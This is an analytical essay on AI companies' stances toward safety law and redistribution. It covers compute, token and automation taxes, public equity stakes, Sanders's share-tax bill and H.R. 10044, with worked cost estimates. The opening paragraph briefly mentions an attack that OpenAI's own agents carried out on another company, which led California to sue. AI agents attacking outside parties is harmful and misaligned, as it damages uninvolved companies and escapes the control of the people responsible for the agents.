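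Other positions did change afterwards. In his September essay, Amodei gave the speed of AI progress since roughly the summer as one of his reasons for wanting to slow down. OpenAI moved further. In June it had said that CAISI shouldn't approve or block releases, but on 30 November Altman and Brockman wrote that progress beyond successive levels of capability "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place", as Deutscher reported. They may have learned from their own agents' attack on another company. But they also had good legal and political reasons to make concessions, because California had sued OpenAI over the attack two weeks earlier and Democrats had just won Congress. OpenAI could make its position clearer by saying who would judge the safeguards and whether that body could stop a release.

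Anthropic changed its position on preemption more than once. It fought the moratorium in 2025, set a demanding condition for preemption in June 2026, circulated a draft that didn't meet it, and then asked for a federal floor. Cimino promised to revise the draft about two weeks before the 3 November election, so the election result can't have caused that first retreat. Anger from safety groups is a simpler explanation. The company may also have expected the Democrats to win, but it was returning to a position it had taken when Republicans were in charge.

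The election made a weak federal ceiling harder to pass. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Trump can still veto a strict law, so the states may keep setting the toughest rules for some time. A company that endorses a federal floor now gives up less than Anthropic did in June 2025, when the House had just passed the moratorium. If a bill in 2027 offers relief from state laws in return for mild duties, Anthropic's response will be better evidence than the November essay.

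## Compute taxes and public stakes in AI companies

AI companies' letters, amendments and donations show fairly well where they stand on safety law. The evidence on redistribution is mostly papers and interviews, in which a company can call for sharing AI's gains without saying who should pay. Ramzanali sorts 34 possible taxes by who would pay them, from data centre operators and chip importers to ordinary employers.

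### Who would pay

A compute tax charges for the hardware or electricity used for AI. In August 2026 Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, proposed an excise tax on data centres that mainly handle AI work, according to Nextgov's *Senate Finance panel’s top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers* (2026). Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes a bill by Representative Andrea Salinas that would charge larger data centres 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity. Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year. A data centre drawing one gigawatt all year would owe about $88 million. The operator would pay the tax and then try to recover the money from developers, who would raise their own prices. Because training takes a lot of computing power, a developer would bear some of the tax before its model had earned anything.

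A token tax applies later, when someone uses the model. An article in The American Prospect points out that developers already track usage to bill their largest customers, so they have most of the records the tax would need. The developer sends the money to the government, but its customers may pay most of it. In 2020 Britain introduced a 2% tax on the revenue of large digital services, and Google began adding a 2% fee to advertisements shown there. Developers could pass on a token tax in the same way, especially if their rivals owed it too.

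A tax on automated labour would charge employers that replace workers with machines or software. Replacement is hard to measure. If an insurer cuts its claims staff from 100 to 60 after buying an AI system, officials could tax the 40 lost jobs. But a new insurer that opened with 20 people and the same system would not have dismissed anyone and might owe nothing. The tax would affect AI developers mainly through lost sales.

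A capital gains tax applies to the rise in an asset's price, normally when the owner sells. It would be paid by the founders, staff and investors of AI companies rather than by the companies. Owners can postpone the tax for decades by keeping their shares, and under US law their heirs never owe it on gains made before they inherit. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) therefore assumes that the richest fifth of households pay an effective rate of about 9% on their gains, a third of their average tax rate.

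Who pays for a public wealth fund depends on how the fund gets its shares. If the government buys them at the market price, taxpayers or lenders supply the money. The AI company loses nothing, and the extra demand may raise its share price. If the company gives the fund new shares, its existing owners pay, because each holds a smaller part of the company. A tax payable in shares has the same effect without the owners' consent.

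### The economists' case for and against taxing compute

In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) favour taxing AI where people consume it and oppose, for now, taxing the equipment that produces it. In their view, a token tax on a consumer chatbot works like a sales tax. They compare a compute tax, which makes data centres more expensive to build, to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Less investment would slow growth, leaving less income to share.

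They also want to exempt sales between businesses. Suppose a developer sells $100 of tokens to a software company, which uses them in a $200 product for a consumer. Without the exemption, a 3% tax would collect $3 on the first sale and $6 on the second, a total of 4.5% of the final price. A company that made the whole product itself would owe only 3%, so the tax would favour companies large enough to own their suppliers.

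This exemption would affect the developers unequally. SemiAnalysis estimates, in a figure included in Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from software that calls its models directly. Businesses buy much of this access, so the exemption would cover many of Anthropic's sales, while OpenAI's consumer subscriptions would stay taxable. Korinek holds an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, but the company had no input into the analysis. Economists commonly recommend exempting business purchases from sales taxes.

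Korinek and Lockwood would accept something like a compute tax in a very different economy. Wages, household spending and taxable profits could all become small relative to output if AI systems ran companies by themselves and reinvested nearly everything. Governments might then have to tax the resources AI systems accumulated, because little else would be left to tax.

Dynan and colleagues mention compute taxes only briefly, but their analysis of capital taxes explains why governments may want such revenue. In their most disruptive scenario, productivity grows one percentage point a year faster than in official projections, the number of workers falls by 6%, and all the extra income goes to capital owners in the richest fifth of the population. After 30 years, this growth has reduced federal debt by 49% of GDP. The reduction would be 94% of GDP if labour income in the richest fifth rose as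 well. The figures differ because they assume the government collects about 15% of the new capital income, compared with an average of 25.9% of the richest fifth's income.

Higher taxes on capital would recover some of this revenue, but they would also reduce saving and investment, and capital can move abroad. A compute tax has the same two weaknesses. The Tax Foundation, which Leddy cites, warns that Wyden's plan could push data centres overseas. The plan would also stop data centre owners from deducting the full cost of new equipment at once. The Tax Foundation objects that delaying the deductions would discourage investment without raising much revenue in the long run, since the owners would still deduct the same total.

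Dynan and colleagues note that some supporters of these taxes want AI to develop more slowly, and for them lost investment is less of an objection. But even for them a compute tax is poorly targeted, because it taxes the computing behind a hospital's scheduling software at the same rate as the computing used to train a dangerous model. Leddy reports that Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings expect a special AI tax to slow adoption and think it may raise too little to help with the national debt. They would tax capital more broadly.

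The economists' argument about revenue is the stronger one while people still do most of the work. A developer can oppose a compute tax for reasons beyond its own profits, so whether it supports the taxes economists prefer is a better guide to whether it accepts redistribution.

### What an $850 billion company would lose

A hypothetical developer has $50 billion in annual revenue, all from selling tokens, and a market value of $850 billion, but makes no profit.

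| Measure | Who pays | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3% token tax | Customers pay 80% and the company 20% | $1.5 billion a year, of which the company bears $0.3 billion |
| Higher tax on profits | The company, once it makes a profit | Nothing for now |
| Higher capital gains tax | Shareholders, when they sell | Nothing to the company |
| Public fund buys 3% of the shares | Taxpayers or lenders | Nothing to the company or its owners |
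| Company gives away 3% of its shares | Existing shareholders | $25.5 billion, once |
| Company gives away 5% of its shares | Existing shareholders | $42.5 billion, once |
| Tax of 50%, paid in shares | Existing shareholders | $425 billion, once |

The token tax would cost the company far less in one year than even a small gift of shares, but the company would pay it every year. Suppose investors expect the company eventually to keep 30% of its revenue as profit. The $0.3 billion it would bear each year is 0.6% of revenue, so a permanent tax would take 2% of those profits (0.6 ÷ 30) and lower the company's value by about 2%, or $17 billion. If competition kept the company from raising prices at all, the tax would take 10% of profits and cost shareholders $85 billion, more than three times as much as giving away 3% of the shares. These estimates don't include sales lost because of higher prices.

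The expected cost of the token tax can be much lower if the tax starts only when a condition is met. If investors saw only a 10% chance that it would ever start, its expected cost would fall from $17 billion to $1.7 billion.

A company can endorse several kinds of redistribution at little cost to itself. An unprofitable developer can support a higher tax on profits, and any developer can support a fund that buys its shares with public money. Executives who call for a higher capital gains tax are offering more of their own money than the company's, if the tax takes effect before they sell their shares. Giving up shares costs the owners much more, as does an immediate tax that the company can't pass on.

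### Altman's and Amodei's early proposals

In his March 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman proposed that companies above a certain size give a public fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year. He also proposed a 2.5% annual tax on privately held land. Under this plan, the company in the example would give the fund about $21 billion of shares in the first year, and after ten years the fund would own about 22% of the company.

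The timing counts in Altman's favour, because ChatGPT did not yet exist and no one in Congress was close to taking shares from AI companies. But OpenAI was much smaller then, and other companies would have borne most of the cost.

In May 2025 Amodei suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models, which the government would redistribute. According to Osmonbekov, he said the tax was against his economic interest but a "reasonable solution to the problem". Amodei specified both the rate and the revenue to be taxed, but no such tax seemed likely to pass at the time.

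His company, Anthropic, was more cautious that October. Its *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025) collected nine groups of ideas, many from outside economists, including taxes on tokens and compute, value-added taxes and national wealth funds. Anthropic said these "don’t necessarily represent Anthropic's own policy positions", but it also said that taxes on tokens and compute deserved serious study, even though they would reduce its revenue and profits.

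Others have sometimes left out Anthropic's disclaimer when describing its ideas. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders later told the Senate that Anthropic had called for "national sovereign wealth funds". The phrase matches a heading in the company's October list, but the list presented the funds as an idea worth studying.

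### The companies' papers of 2026

On 6 April 2026 OpenAI published a 13-page paper on industrial policy. Angelo (2026) reported in *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess* that OpenAI wrote that policymakers "could rebalance the tax base" through higher taxes on top capital gains, corporate income or sustained AI-driven returns. OpenAI also suggested exploring "taxes related to automated labor", but the passage gives no rates. OpenAI was losing money, so a higher corporate income tax would have fallen first on its profitable rivals.

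The wealth fund proposed in the paper could cost OpenAI more. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026), AI companies would supply part of the starting money. The fund would invest in AI developers and companies that use AI, and citizens would receive the returns. OpenAI also proposed unemployment payments that would rise automatically when measures of job displacement passed set thresholds. Altman described the paper as a starting point and said some of its ideas would be bad.

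Two months later, Anthropic (2026) published an economic policy framework with responses to three levels of unemployment.

At about 5%, Anthropic would give every American a capital account that could hold shares in AI companies, along with wage insurance and training grants. At about 10%, it would expand unemployment insurance. It would also support rules that slow employers' replacement of workers, as long as they apply to every company. Such rules could reduce Anthropic's sales, so supporting them is more costly than supporting training grants.

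Anthropic raised new taxes only for a scenario in which unemployment exceeds "historical peaks". It did not say which peak it meant. US unemployment reached 14.8% in April 2020 and about 25% in 1933, so the taxes could begin at very different unemployment rates. Anthropic listed higher capital gains taxes, taxes on consumption and levies on tokens, compute or AI revenue as possibilities, and said it was "ready and willing to pay our fair share". But it also wrote, "We are not yet ready to advocate specific policies for this scenario."

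Alongside the framework, Anthropic pledged $200 million for research on economic policies and $150 million for an early-career fellowship programme. The research could help governments choose better policies. But the two pledges total $350 million, less than one year of the 3% revenue tax Amodei suggested in 2025. At Anthropic's annual revenue rate of $14 billion in February 2026, that tax would have raised $420 million in a year, and the company's revenue has grown quickly since.

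Amodei went further in his own essay that week, and came closer than the framework to proposing a tax on Anthropic. According to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*, he proposed a universal basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, and said that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for it.

Dynan and colleagues estimate that paying each person $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion. A 3% token tax on the company in the example would raise $1.5 billion, so it would take over 3,000 such companies to fund the payments. Funding a basic income from AI companies would therefore require a far larger industry or a much higher tax.

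### OpenAI's offer of shares

OpenAI first raised the idea of a government stake in the company with the White House more than a year before June 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026). In early July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5%. That stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026).

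Altman wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same share of its equity, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. The shares would go into a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays the state's residents dividends from oil wealth. The same percentage wouldn't demand the same sacrifice from each company's AI business, though, because 5% of Google's parent company would also include 5% of its search engine.

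A person familiar with the talks told Axios they were "very preliminary" (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism for public stakes existed when Trump expressed interest in them that June.

Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) argues that giving away a small stake before a stock market listing costs relatively little and earns political goodwill. The goodwill is real, but a 5% stake in OpenAI is worth $42.6 billion, which is a large cost whether or not the shares are listed. OpenAI's other owners would keep 95% of the company, so they would profit if having the government as a shareholder raised its total value by more than about 5.3%.

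It might do so if the government became a friendlier regulator or a bigger customer. Tom's Hardware notes that news of the offer came days after Washington delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model. OpenAI had raised the idea a year earlier, so the delay can't have prompted it, but the delay gave the company another reason to pursue it. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit.

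A public stake could also weaken safety regulation. Suppose that blocking a dangerous model would reduce the example company's value by 10%, or $85 billion. A government with 5% of the shares would lose $4.25 billion by blocking it, and one with half would lose $42.5 billion. Leddy reports that Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that a government can't neutrally regulate a company it partly owns. Legislators could reduce the conflict by giving the shares to individual citizens or to a fund with no say over regulation, but the budget might still come to depend on the dividends.

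### Musk, Google, Meta and Microsoft

According to Leddy, Musk has called for a universal income, paid by government cheque, in response to job losses from AI. Such an income would cost xAI nothing unless a tax on xAI helped pay for it, so his call is weak evidence that he would accept redistribution from his own companies.

OpenAI executives reportedly suggested that Google, Meta and Anthropic give similar stakes, but there was no sign in July that any had agreed, according to Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In*. It also cites a CNBC report that the Trump administration and Anthropic had not discussed a stake.

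In a 2017 speech at Harvard, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said society should explore ideas like universal basic income. This was long before Meta had a large AI business to tax, and he did not commit the company to paying for it. In January 2026, Microsoft promised not to ask towns for property tax cuts on its new data centres. That promise has a measurable cost, but it concerns existing taxes, and Microsoft could withdraw it. Osmonbekov reports that Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, has recently called for taxes on tokens and robots, but Gates left the company's board in 2020, so his views aren't evidence of its position.

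### Sanders's 50% tax

On 18 June 2026 Sanders introduced his one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, as the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. Companies would owe the tax if they received more than $200 million a year from AI, a category that covers data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics as well as models. They would have 90 days to separate their AI business from their other businesses, and the government would take shares only in the AI business.

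Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would run the fund. They could use its votes to block company decisions they judged harmful to the public. Sanders expects the fund to hold about $7 trillion and pay every American more than $1,000 a year, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders’ AI bill would hand the public half of OpenAI* (2026).

These payments would be hard to finance. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* points out that the fund would have to pay out 5% of its value each year but could not sell its shares. Its half of the example company would be worth $425 billion, so it would need $21.25 billion a year from that holding. If the money came from dividends, private shareholders would receive the same amount, so the company would have to pay out $42.5 billion, or 85% of its revenue, although it makes no profit.

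The threshold is also abrupt. A company with $199 million in AI receipts would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would give up half its AI business. A start-up near the threshold might sell itself to a larger company or delay its growth. Axios also questions how a large technology company could separate its AI business from the rest. The split would be especially awkward for Musk, who had merged xAI into SpaceX.

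The developers have said little in public about the bill itself. Altman met Sanders that June and agreed that the public should have a stake in AI companies, Osmonbekov reports, but the two still disagreed widely about its size. According to The Next Web, Sanders dismissed a voluntary offer of "5 per cent of our profits" as buying off the public. A company without profits would pay nothing under such an offer, whereas 5% of OpenAI's shares was worth tens of billions of dollars. OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer when Osmonbekov asked whether they supported the proposed taxes or public ownership. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, called the plan "straight up confiscation of property".

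OpenAI's offer of 5% is more likely to reflect concern about the Trump administration, or a wish to calm public anger before it led to a stricter bill with a better chance of passing, than fear of Sanders's 50%. Giving away 5% costs the example company's owners $42.5 billion and losing half costs them $425 billion. Under the earlier condition for accommodation, fear of the larger loss would therefore justify the gift only if Sanders's bill had more than a 10% chance of passing without it. The chance was probably much lower in a Republican Congress. FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026) lists no action on the bill after the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it.

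### The token tax in Congress

A much milder bill is a better test of the companies' promises. On 6 August 2026, U.S. Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (H.R. 10044). A large AI company would owe the larger of 2% of the market value of the tokens it processes and 3% of its receipts from AI services and some related transactions. The rates would rise with unemployment, and the revenue would pay for a jobs programme.

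The example company sells all its tokens, so it would owe 3% of $50 billion, or $1.5 billion. Another company might sell $10 billion of tokens and give away $40 billion worth in a free product funded by advertising. It would owe $1 billion, the larger of 3% of its AI receipts ($0.3 billion) and 2% of the value of all its tokens ($1 billion). Without the second calculation, Google and Meta could avoid much of the tax by giving AI away and earning money from advertising instead.

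Open-weight models create a different gap, because a company can run one on its own computers without buying tokens. Under the bill, that company would pay the tax if it used the model to cut workforce costs, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar. Officials would then have to determine why an employer had adopted the model, which is the same measurement problem that a tax on automated labour has.

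Amodei called the same 3% rate reasonable in 2025. The tax would start a year after enactment, according to PolicyRisk, which summarises bills, and would apply even at low unemployment. Anthropic's June framework would delay such taxes until unemployment had passed its historical peaks. The company may object to the early start or to spending the money on a jobs programme, but it could say so and propose an amendment. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, was more specific. He told Fortune that his company was willing to pay a 10% tax on its AI token usage, which would make adding AI features to its products more expensive.

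Silence towards one journalist doesn't show that Anthropic or OpenAI opposes the bill. Legislators could learn more from the companies' lobbying reports. US companies that lobby Congress must report every quarter which bills they discussed, and the reports for July to September 2026 are the first that could mention H.R. 10044. But companies don't have to say which side they took, so legislators would still need to ask. They could also ask about Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund, the subject of Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026).

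Building unions allied with the companies opposed an attempt to end Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centres, which is some indirect evidence of the companies' own position on tax breaks. A developer can sincerely support one tax and defend relief from another, but the exemption saves it money now, while most of the taxes it has proposed have no start date.

### Rates, dates and bills

A redistribution proposal is easiest to hold a company to if it has a rate, a starting date and a bill the company supports. None of the developers' recent proposals has all three.

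| Proposal | Rate or amount | Start | Bill the company has endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's token tax (May 2025) | 3% of revenue from model use | Not set | None |
| Anthropic's list (October 2025) | None | Depends on how badly AI disrupts work | None |
| OpenAI's paper (April 2026) | None for its main tax ideas | Not set | None |
| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | None for new taxes | When unemployment exceeds historical peaks | None |
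| OpenAI's reported offer (July 2026) | 5% of its shares | Not set | None |

The other tests of genuine support give mixed results. Altman in 2021 and Amodei in 2025 both spoke before they faced a serious threat of taxation, which is good evidence that they believed in the idea. Amodei's tax would also have cost Anthropic a larger share of its revenue than it would have cost Google, which also earns money from search advertising. Anthropic's $350 million is a real commitment, but it pays for research and fellowships, which don't help to pass a tax.

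Both men's records look weaker on persistence. Altman's 2021 plan would have given the public about 22% of a large company over ten years, while OpenAI's reported offer five years later was a one-time 5%. Amodei proposed a 3% tax in 2025, but his company's later framework specifies no rate and depends on unemployment reaching record levels. In both cases the proposal shrank or became vaguer as the company grew more valuable and a tax became more likely.

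Part of this has an innocent explanation. An executive can suggest a number in an interview, but a company that puts one in an official document has to defend it to investors. Amodei's June essay also still named taxes on AI companies, and OpenAI's 5% would cost its owners more than anything Anthropic has offered, if OpenAI does hand over the shares. Still, the public evidence that either company wants redistribution is weaker than the evidence that Anthropic wants safety laws, because Anthropic has backed particular safety bills and spent money on the candidates who support them.

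### Whether conditional support is enough

Anthropic has a serious defence for waiting, because nobody knows how many jobs AI will eliminate, and a tax designed for mass unemployment could do harm if the unemployment never came. US unemployment was 4.3% when Anthropic published the framework. Dynan and colleagues agree that one advantage of waiting is that Congress can aim its policies at the problems that appear.

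Dynan and colleagues also describe the harm of waiting. During the "China shock", when imports displaced many American factory workers, much of the policy debate came only after the damage was entrenched. Delay could be worse with AI, because if the gains go mostly to a small group of owners, those owners may become powerful enough to block taxes planned for later. Dynan and colleagues therefore suggest starting some policies on a small scale, such as modest public purchases of shares, or passing laws now that take effect automatically if conditions worsen.

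If Congress enacts a tax that begins at a certain level of unemployment, the company owes it once unemployment reaches that level. A company that has only promised in a paper to support such a tax can reconsider at that point, and it will have good reason to change its mind. In the example, even if the company could pass on two-thirds of the $1.5 billion annual tax, a $100 million campaign with an even chance of defeating the tax would, on average, save the company more than it cost in the first year.

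Congress would also have to choose the right measure. In the most disruptive scenario that Dynan and colleagues studied, unemployment rises by only two percentage points, because most people who lose work leave the labour force and official figures no longer count them as unemployed. The rate would rise from 4.3% to about 6.3%, well below Anthropic's 10% level and far below historical peaks, even though the economy has lost 6% of its workers and all the new income has gone to capital. Windfall Trust similarly argues that unemployment is a late signal and that hiring and labour force participation might work better.

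Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem. It wants governments to track labour force participation, wages and labour's share of income as well, but keeps unemployment as the main trigger. Dynan and colleagues give the example of a trigger based on capital's share of income, which would more closely measure what these taxes are meant to correct.

Some redistribution has to start before any trigger is met. Anthropic wants to open capital accounts early because they take years to grow. The same reasoning applies to shares in AI companies, since the public would gain most by owning them before they rose in value. Anthropic's framework would let the accounts hold such shares, but the company doesn't promise any of its own. It was preparing to list on the stock market when it published the framework, and Windfall Trust thought that giving the public some of its equity then would have helped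 to show that its commitment was credible.

Anthropic could show that it means its conditional promise on taxes by backing a law now that sets the tax rate and what would trigger it. The law would cost the company almost nothing if the job losses never came, so uncertainty about them is a poor reason to oppose it.
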